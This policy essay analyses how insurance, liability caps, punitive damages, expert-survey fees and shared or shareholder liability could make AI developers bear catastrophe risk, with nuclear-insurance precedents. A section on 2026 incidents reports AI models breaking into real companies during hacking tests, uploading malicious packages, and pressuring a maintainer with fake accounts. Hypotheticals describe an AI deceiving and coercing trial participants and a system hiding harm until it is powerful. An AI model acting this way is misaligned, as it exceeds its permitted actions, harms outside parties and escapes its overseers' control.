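Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance he can lose only his $100,000, so the risk costs him $1,000 on average, a tenth of the average harm. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, an insurer that just breaks even will charge him $5,000. Lowering the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9% would then cut his premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would be worth only $100 to him. The premium also gives him more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile, because he pays for more of the risk in advance.

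He wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, which costs him $1,000 on average. If he buys $1,000 of cover for $100, he has $9,900 left and would still lose all of it in an accident, so his average cost rises to $1,090. The insurer's money would go to his victims, so the policy would help only them. The law therefore has to make cover compulsory for anyone who is judgment-proof.

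### When insurance makes a firm less careful

All this depends on the insurer being able to tell when a customer becomes safer. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Someone with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 has a good reason to be careful. He has less reason if insurance covers $80,000 of that, because he would pay only $20,000 himself.

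Insurance can also weaken the incentive of a firm that an accident would bankrupt anyway, because the premium uses up money the firm would otherwise stand to lose. One of Shavell's examples, read here in millions of dollars, shows this. A firm with $50 million might cause $100 million of harm. A precaution that takes $2.49 million worth of effort lowers the chance of that harm from 15% to 10%, which prevents $5 million of harm on average. The table compares the firm's choices with no insurance rule and with a rule that its assets and cover must add up to $100 million.

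| Rule | What the precaution saves the firm on average | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance required | $2.50 million | Yes, just |
| Insurance required, and the insurer can see the precaution | $5.00 million | Yes |
| Insurance required, but the insurer can't see it | $2.06 million | No |

In the last case the firm pays about $9 million for $59 million of cover, which leaves it only $41 million to lose. Victims would receive full compensation, but harm would be more likely than if the law required no insurance.

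Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. That keeps out the firms with the least to lose and doesn't weaken the others' incentives, but it can shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find instead that when people can reduce the size of the harm rather than its probability, it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity.

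Insurers can see the risks of some kinds of accidents better than others. Trout cites a study in which American drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. Insurance also seems to have reduced large, sudden pollution accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it has had little benefit or has made companies more careless.

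### What a policy adds when the company is rich

The next table shows what owners have at stake in an accident, with and without a $10 billion policy. It includes what they could save on premiums by preventing the accident, but not the cost of the premium itself. The owners lose only what the company has to pay in damages, up to its full value.

| Company's value | Harm | Stake without insurance | Stake if the premium follows the risk | Stake if the premium is flat |
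|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $5 trillion | $1 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| $800 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $800 billion | $5 trillion | $800 billion | $810 billion | $800 billion |

For the small company, the policy multiplies the stake by ten or more if the insurer can see how careful the company is. The $800 billion company could have paid for a $10 billion accident itself, so insurance can't strengthen its incentive to avoid that accident and may remove it. The policy raises the larger company's stake only in the $5 trillion catastrophe, where the victims' claims exceed everything the company has, and then by just over 1%.

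A larger policy would add more. This calculation applies the formula for safety spending to the running example's $800 billion developer, with a premium that follows the risk exactly. The fair premium is just enough to cover the average claim.

| Cover | Extra safety spending | Remaining risk | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.125% | None |
| $2 billion | $2.5 million | 0.1247% | $2.5 million |
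| $20 billion | $25 million | 0.122% | $24 million |
| $1.1 trillion | $865 million | 0.053% | $579 million |
| $5 trillion | $2.0 billion | 0.017% | $862 million |

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies. The $1.1 trillion in the fourth row is roughly the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers. That is less than Anthropic is worth, and the insurers also need it to pay claims for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Only the policy in the last row would give the developer's owners the right incentive, and no insurer could sell it.

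Insurance adds even less incentive to take precautions that limit the damage. In the earlier example, a shutdown system reduced a $5 trillion loss to $2 trillion. An insurer with a $20 billion policy limit would pay $20 billion either way, so it would have no more reason than the owners to want the system.

An insurer's shareholders also have limited liability. If the insurer covered a catastrophe larger than its capital, they would collect premiums in every year without one and lose only that capital when the catastrophe came. This would give them a reason to charge too little and inspect too little. A policy against human extinction would never pay anyone. Regulators try to prevent undercharging and lax inspection by making insurers hold enough capital. European rules require enough to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, or in all but the worst year out of 200. If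 the 0.125% risk in the running example were a yearly figure, the catastrophe would come once in 800 years on average, and an insurer could in principle meet that standard without setting aside anything for it. Trout is more optimistic, because regulators also test how insurers would cope with rare disasters, which forces insurers to study such events.

### What AI policies cover

Most of the insurance policies that now apply to AI were written for other kinds of accidents. A technology company's professional liability policy may pay if its negligently built AI agent gives a customer wrong information or puts a bug in the customer's code. General liability insurance may pay if AI inside a physical product injures someone. Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer could dispute a claim, though American courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor.

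Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout lists others that offer specialist AI cover, including startups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and established insurers such as Munich Re. This cover pays for small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers.

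Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover a developer against catastrophe for up to a few hundred million dollars, but that none would offer much more than $500 million. He expects this cover to cost 6–10% of the policy's limit, whereas ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%.

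At 6–10% of coverage, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million. With the 0.125% risk in the running example, the fair premium would be less than $400,000, so nearly all of the price would be a charge for the insurer's uncertainty about the risk. A developer might therefore lower its premium more by letting the insurer examine its models than by making them safer. Such examinations could still be useful, since an insurer that understands the models can start to reward precautions.

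The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. OpenAI's latest valuation is more than 4,000 times $300 million. Insurance on this scale can help pay for ordinary lawsuits, but it has almost no effect on how much the owners of such a company could lose in a catastrophe.

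### The case for a mandate anyway

Trout accepts that $20 billion of cover would do little to make the largest developers less judgment-proof, and looks for other benefits. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research. In his framework, insurance makes a company less careful by taking over its losses, but the insurer's efforts to reduce claims can make the company more careful. The second effect can outweigh the first only if the company was too careless to begin with and the insurer has the means and the motive to change the company's behavior.

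He finds several reasons to think that AI developers are too careless about catastrophes:

- They are racing for customers, and preventing a rare disaster wins them few.
- Much safety research would help rivals as well as the company that paid for it.
- An accident at one company would damage the reputation of them all.
- Their founders tend to be overconfident.

An insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race. If it covers all of them, it also benefits when one customer's research makes the others safer.

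Some insurers would not make the effort to prevent losses. Trout finds that mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record of doing so, and that insurers specializing in one industry also do well. An insurer with no competitors has more reason to invest in prevention, because no rival can take its customers after it has made them safer. Trout also prefers strict liability because, when victims must prove carelessness, an insurer can save money by helping its customers win in court instead of helping them avoid accidents.

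Trout therefore warns against a rule that makes many companies carry, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident. Insurers would wait to learn the risk from claims, and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more each for named catastrophes, and would forbid captives. Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't form one, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

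The size of the policy would limit how much this insurer spent on preventing catastrophes. Suppose it covers five developers for $2 billion each, and a research program would lower each one's yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The insurer would save an average of $10 million a year in claims, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on the research. If each catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, the same research would be worth $25 billion a year to everyone else.

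Inspections cost much less than research, so the insurer could afford them. It could also refuse to cover a developer that ignored its advice, and if insurance were mandatory, that developer would have to stop. This power doesn't depend on the size of the policy, and it is probably the best argument for Trout's plan. But an insurer that used it would act much like a licensing agency, and if the insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it. Each developer would want the others to be careful, but together they might settle on standards that none of them found expensive.

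### The record in cyber insurance

Insurers that cover hacking have dealt with a technology that changes too fast for past claims to be a reliable guide. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that these insurers' record is a warning for AI. By Trout's account, they found that cyber insurers set premiums largely by facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, and struggle to price the risk of a particular company. Insurers have also hired lawyers for their customers, and those lawyers kept damaging information about breaches hidden. That reduces what a company has to pay but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

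Trout replies that a crude premium is still useful. If a developer pays more for cover when it deploys its models more widely, it has a reason to deploy them less, even if more testing wouldn't lower its premium. Insurers can also set conditions. For example, some cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

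He also points out that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32% of their premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough in total, helped by low coverage limits and many exclusions, but not that they improved anyone's security. That depends on whether a company pays less when it becomes safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case on that question, and AI developers would probably be harder to assess than ordinary companies' computer networks.

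### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty with AI goes beyond missing probabilities, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The paper borrows an idea from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The paper proposes doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, would estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost.

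Past surprises suggest the exercise would be worthwhile. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers, who had modeled pandemics, came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and they lost heavily.

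But with only a good estimate of the average risk, an insurer would charge every developer the same premium. To charge a careful developer less, it needs to know how much a particular precaution lowers the chance of disaster. Scenarios can help if they describe what would have stopped each disaster, which is one reason Carpenter and colleagues want them to be detailed. Even so, underwriters would rely on judgment for a long time.

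### How nuclear insurance works in the United States

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because its insurers also had to price accidents that had hardly ever happened. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy insurance and capped their liability.

Each owner of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024 (American Nuclear Society). If an accident does more damage than that, all owners of large reactors share the excess equally, up to a maximum. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor and counts 95 reactors, for a total of $15 billion, or $15.5 billion with the private insurance. A surcharge of up to 5%, mainly for legal costs, raises the total above $16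 billion, the figure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further help.

The Act also requires the reactor's own insurance to pay, even if a supplier caused the accident. Insurers then don't have to reserve money for several companies' policies against the same disaster, so they can offer a single larger policy. But suppliers have less to lose from careless work.

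A pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides the first layer. Its engineers inspect the plants and can add a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports, so these insurers can apparently tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one. Their premiums were also a better guide to the overall risk than the government's estimate. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, though they may have expected fewer accidents than this, since insurers usually add a margin for uncertainty. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the figure calculated from the premiums more accurate.

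The second layer gives an owner much less reason to be careful, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $158 million as the owner of every other reactor. An owner that prevented a $15.5 billion accident at its own plant would save only about 1% of the second layer, though it would also save the plant. Owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens, and the amount doesn't depend on how safe their plants are.

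### Three Mile Island and what followed

The second layer, which Congress created in 1975, did give owners a reason to watch each other. But they set up no effective system for doing so until after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979.

The insurance worked well as compensation. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that adjusters immediately advanced money to evacuated families for living expenses. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and never needed the second layer. But American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant before the accident, so insurance had failed to prevent at least this accident.

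Nuclear plant owners realized that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Owners have to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the mutual now uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute passed the warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

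This is the best evidence that companies in a dangerous industry can police each other. But the mutual mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Neighbors benefit because the precautions that prevent those losses also protect them. An AI developer's own property, however, might survive a disaster that its model caused elsewhere. The nuclear institute could also rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant.

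Trout proposes similar rules for the worst AI accidents. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, without proof of carelessness, and would have to carry insurance. He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would produce little extra care, because developers would already be taking most of the useful precautions. Whether this is true depends on how risk falls as spending rises. In the running example, if the owners feared only the capped liability and could pay it in full, raising the cap from $200 billion to $5 trillion would increase their safety spending from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion and cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.02%.

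### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for all the damage from an accident, with no cap, but in 2011 it required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. In March of that year a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. By 2023 the government expected compensation alone to cost ¥9.2 trillion, about 77 times the required security.

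The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay that and stay in business. The government set up a public body to fund compensation, and the company and other nuclear operators are to repay the money over decades. In 2012 the state put ¥1 trillion into the company and took a majority of the voting rights. The existing shareholders lost most of their money, but they kept their shares in a company that would otherwise probably have gone bankrupt.

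Even without a cap in the law, the owners' losses were therefore limited by the company's wealth and the government's decisions. The government had good reasons to step in, since victims needed money and Tokyo needed electricity. A government might have similar reasons to rescue an AI developer whose models run hospitals, banks or the army. Owners who expect a rescue have less to lose, so an unlimited liability law may give them less reason to be careful than its wording suggests.

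### What the cap is worth

The Price-Anderson cap on liability subsidizes American reactor owners, because they don't pay for the risk of damage above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

The value of the subsidy depends heavily on how likely a very bad accident is. Suppose one in a hundred core accidents did $100 billion of damage beyond the cap. If core accidents happened once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, as the government used to think, the subsidy would be worth $50,000 a year per reactor. If they happened once in 400 years, as the insurers' premiums implied, it would be worth $2.5 million.

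An AI developer gets the same kind of subsidy without any special law, because limited liability and its finite wealth cap what it would pay. If the developer in the running example bought $20 billion of cover, the average harm to outsiders would still be $6.1 billion, of which the policy would pay $24 million.

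## Can developers be made to pay before a catastrophe instead of after it?

A rich developer could pay in advance for a small risk of causing $5 trillion of harm, even though no developer could pay for the harm itself. The $800 billion developer in the running example leaves a 0.125% risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe. That is an average of $6.3 billion of harm to outsiders, which the developer could afford to pay today. If it were charged for this average harm, and the charge fell as it became safer, its owners would spend $4.1 billion on safety, the same amount as if they expected to pay for the whole catastrophe. The charge would then be $0.9 billion.

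Charging developers before a catastrophe also works when nobody would be left to sue afterward, but it is hard to find someone who can estimate the risk. The table compares the main proposals, including two that collect only after a catastrophe but from people who would otherwise pay nothing. All of them address limits on losses, and none restores gains that a cap or a tax has taken away.

| Proposal | What is charged | When | Whose estimate of risk | Cut-off it repairs |
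|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The average harm from the larger disaster the developer risked | After a small accident | A jury's | Too little money to pay; nobody able to sue |
| Government indemnity | A fee equal to the average harm | Before each large training run | Surveyed experts' | Too little money to pay; nobody able to sue |
| Shared liability | Damages that a rival cannot pay | After a catastrophe | A formula's, based on size and computing power | Too little money to pay |
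| Deposit | A fixed sum, returned if nothing goes wrong | Before deployment | The regulator's | Owners taking money out before victims can claim it |
| Shareholder liability | Damages beyond the company's assets | After a catastrophe | The shareholders' own | Limited liability |

### A small accident that triggers a large payment

Courts usually award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and occasionally add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, wants courts to use punitive damages to charge AI developers for disasters that could have happened. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company that asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill.

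Those patients can sue, and the company can pay them. But the company also released a system that would hurt people to reach its goal, and it could not have been sure the damage would stop at a few hundred patients. Weil would ask the jury how likely a far worse outcome should have looked to the company at release. The company would then also pay for the expected harm from that outcome.

Suppose 300 patients receive $1 million each, or $300 million in total. Weil imagines a system with one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the possible million deaths and $82 billion from possible extinction, so the punitive damages would be $83 billion. Almost all of that depends on the probability of extinction. If the jury put that probability at one in ten million, the punitive damages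 would be about $9 billion.

The calculation leaves out disasters small enough to insure, because ordinary damages can deal with them. As Weil understands it, insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a company that proved it could buy more cover.

Some dangerous systems will never have a small accident, so the developers of those that do have to pay more. If a quarter of dangerous systems have a small accident, each award must be four times the average harm for developers to expect to pay in full. The table applies this calculation to the running example.

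| Chance of a small accident | Award if the remaining risk is 0.125% | Award if the remaining risk is 0.017% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $25 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | $625 billion | $86 billion |
| 0.1% | $6.3 trillion | $862 billion |

In the first three rows, the developer can pay the award and saves a lot by becoming safer. In the last row, the developer is judgment-proof again, because both awards are more than the company is worth and the owners lose the same $800 billion either way. The method therefore works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

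Leaving out the adjustment would also weaken the incentive. If the chance of a small accident were 25% and juries awarded only the average harm, the owners would spend $3.0 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.05%.

Weil would also have courts treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes storing explosives in a town and carries strict liability. Weil proposes this because a victim suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the system safe. Courts also rarely ask whether a company should have built a product at all.

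### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed their models had done similar things, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

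The victims might not need strict liability, because they could argue that the company should have taken the obvious precaution of keeping the test off the internet. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm made by a model escapes from a test and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might be liable for negligence.

A developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals ran tests the same way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

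Ordinary damages for the break-ins would probably be small. Suppose one developer's victims spent $5 million on investigation and repairs, and a jury decided that the model's reckless behavior had created a one in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion cyberattack. The expected harm from that risk would be $500 million, a hundred times the compensation.

Weil would then adjust the award for how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. If only a tenth of the danger came from tests, and the cheapest way to prevent the break-ins was to check the internet connection, the punitive damages would be $50 million. If the cheapest way was to retrain the model to stop when a target looked real, the damages would be the full $500 million, because retraining would also make the model safer after its release.

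In a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, which suggests that the model was a large part of the problem.

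If that test had harmed someone, the victim might have found it hard to sue the institute, because the law often shields governments. Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that the threat of damages does little to influence officials, who care more about political consequences than financial ones.

### Accidents that never happen or never come to light

Some catastrophes may come without a small accident as a warning. A very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, or hide the harm it had already done. Weil accepts that his plan would give developers too little reason to prevent such a disaster, and that it would need other policies too. But he points out that small accidents don't have to happen for the plan to work. If developers expect that a dangerous system will probably cause one, the threat of damages is enough to make them careful.

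That threat could also lead developers to prevent small accidents, which serve as warnings, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer facing a 25% chance of a $25 billion award would pay up to $6.3 billion to eliminate small accidents, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil shares this concern, and his adjustment is meant to address it by reserving the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have prevented a catastrophe, but a jury would have to identify those accidents.

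Developers might also hide accidents. Anthropic published its own account of the break-ins, and it might have published less if each one could have cost it $500 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company that fears a negligence suit may avoid investigating or recording its models' risks, because the records could help a victim in court. Compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers would be better remedies than increasing awards to make up for accidents that stay secret. If half of all accidents came to light, doubling the awards would make the average payment right, but it would also double what a company saved by hiding an accident.

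Juries would have to guess probabilities that experts disagree about by factors of a thousand or more. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering after hearing experts from both sides. Their errors matter little if the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average. But this holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $625 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $125 billion or $1,125 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer worth $800 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only about $463 billion.

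The plan also faces legal obstacles. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the drug trial, a ratio of nine would limit the award to $2.7 billion instead of $83 billion. Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules. State legislatures could stop requiring malice or recklessness, and he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns.

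Developers could also move to a country with weaker laws. They would still be liable for harm they cause in countries with stronger laws, but victims there might find few assets to claim. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments.

### A fee based on a survey of experts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) criticizes Weil's plan partly because developers wouldn't know which accident would lead to a huge award, and might think good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government program in which developers would pay a fee before every training run above a certain size, and the government would take on the risk of disaster.

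A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Every year or so, it would ask outside experts and the developers how likely each disaster was for a model of a given size. The fee would be the harm multiplied by the probability. In the running example, it would be $6.3 billion at a risk of 0.125% and $0.9 billion at 0.017%.

The fee has to depend on how careful each developer is. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model. Trout himself criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants once paid for a government guarantee because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. He also mentions fees for individual developers, which would reward other precautions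 if the survey asked about each developer separately.

Experts might not bother to think hard, or might give the answer they thought the agency wanted. Trout would pay them through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. Its score is

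ln(share of experts who gave the answer / average share that experts predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. Experts also earn money for accurate predictions.

Suppose experts are asked whether a model is dangerous. They all know that 60% of experts would notice warning signs in a dangerous model and 20% would notice them in a safe one, and they initially think the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An expert who notices warning signs takes them as evidence that others have noticed them too, and expects half the experts to answer "dangerous." An expert who notices none expects only a third to do so. The table shows each expert's average score if everyone else is honest.

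| What the expert has noticed | Score for answering "dangerous" | Score for answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No warning signs | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Experts who have noticed warning signs benefit from answering honestly because they expect "dangerous" to be a more common answer than the others will predict. This is true only if they expect most of the others to answer honestly too.

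Developers have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. In a survey of 200 people, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.125% would reduce its fee by about $31 million. The agency could offer a larger reward than that for honest answers, but it would be cheaper to ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer could then gain only by exaggerating its rivals' risks, so Trout would make sure most respondents were independent experts. He would also fine respondents who coordinated their answers, reward whistleblowers, and ban private surveys just before the official one.

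The method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but those estimates could all be wrong. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of them said 25% or more. If experts thought a single training run had a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $820 billion, more than the developer in the running example is worth. In practice that fee would ban the training run, and whether the ban was sensible would depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

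Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. For the worst disasters, his program amounts to a tax. It can still make developers more careful because they pay it before any disaster happens.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research. Under his method, quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million and the others gave nothing, the government would add nothing. The government's money therefore goes to research that several developers find useful.

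### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would still charge developers after a catastrophe, but would collect from more companies. If a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it had caused, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system for protecting insurance customers, in which surviving insurers cover some of the claims of one that fails. A formula based on computing power, model size and revenue would set each developer's share, so riskier companies would pay more.

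The table assumes five developers worth $800 billion each. It also assumes, optimistically, that their shares would keep their value after an AI catastrophe.

| Harm | Paid by the developer that caused it | Paid by the other four | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $125 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $800 billion | $3.2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | $800 billion | $3.2 trillion | $12 trillion |
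| $820 trillion (1% of the world's people) | $800 billion | $3.2 trillion | $816 trillion |

Victims of the $5 trillion catastrophe would receive five times as much as under ordinary liability. But the developer that caused it would still lose $800 billion, so it would have no more reason to be careful. Any extra safety would have to come from its four rivals, who would together lose $3.2 trillion. If all five could agree on precautions and share the cost, they would spend $3.7 billion on making that developer safe and reduce the remaining risk from 0.125% to 0.025%.

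Friedman expects AI developers to try to police one another. They might share safety tools, audit each other or set up a mutual insurer that charged careless members more. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest American law firms insure one another this way, although they compete for clients. But American reactor owners began to watch each other effectively only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and AI developers would have even more trouble because a useful inspection would reveal secrets worth billions to a competitor.

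Developers that are allowed to cooperate on safety may cooperate on other things too. The explicit antitrust exemption that Friedman suggests could let them agree on weak standards or obstruct new competitors. They would have a legitimate reason to keep out a small company, since they would have to pay for its disasters, but they would also benefit from having less competition. They might also help one another hide accidents, because a developer that had to pay part of a rival's damages would want the rival to win in court.

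Shared liability may not slow a race, either. In Tan's model, a loss that hits both players, no matter who causes it, doesn't discourage either from going first. Friedman's plan would create more of that kind of loss, so it would slow the race only if developers used it as a reason to negotiate a slower pace.

Requiring rivals to start paying before a developer ran out of money could even make that developer less careful. Friedman's simplest solution is to have rivals pay only after the developer's money is gone. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company that is close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful company buy its technology. He therefore considers having rivals pay earlier through loans that the developer would have to repay.

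### Deposits and liability for shareholders

A regulator could require a deposit from a developer before the developer releases a model, and return the money a few years later if nothing has gone wrong. The Texas drilling bonds worked similarly, and damage fell sharply after the state required them.

If the $800 billion developer deposited $20 billion of its own cash, its owners would have no more to lose than before, because a catastrophe would already cost them everything. Victims would be better off, since the owners could not pay the $20 billion out as dividends before anyone sued. To have more to lose, the owners would have to put in new money. An extra $20 billion would raise their stake to $820 billion and lower the remaining risk only from 0.125% to 0.122%.

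A deposit is more useful if the developer can lose it for breaking a safety rule, even when no catastrophe occurs. The deposit then doesn't have to match the harm from a catastrophe. It only has to be large enough that the developer expects to lose more by breaking the rule than by complying. Suppose a regulator requires $4.1 billion of safety spending instead of the $2.1 billion that the owners would choose. Complying costs the owners $1.1 billion after subtracting what they gain from lower risk to themselves. If breaking the rule meant losing a $20 billion deposit, they would comply as long as they thought the chance of getting caught was above 6%.

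Lawmakers could also weaken shareholders' limited liability. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed that shareholders pay any damages that their company cannot, in proportion to their shares. After the $5 trillion catastrophe, the company would pay $800 billion, and a shareholder with 1% of it would owe $42 billion of the remaining $4.2 trillion. Few investors could pay that, and pension funds would probably sell their shares to buyers whom courts couldn't easily reach.

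A smaller extra liability, like the one shareholders of many American banks had before the 1930s, would be easier to collect. If shareholders of the $800 billion developer owed an amount equal to the value of their shares, the most they could lose would double to $1.6 trillion. They would spend $2.8 billion on safety, and the remaining risk would fall by half, to 0.063%. That reduction is far larger than a realistic deposit would achieve, and the liability wouldn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. However, it would make raising money more expensive for a developer, and a country that introduced it alone might lose developers to its neighbors.

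### Why testing and liability work better together

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers whose algorithms may harm outsiders in unpredictable ways. They find that neither compulsory testing nor required official approval produces the best outcome by itself. But if testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close, even when developers have limited liability.

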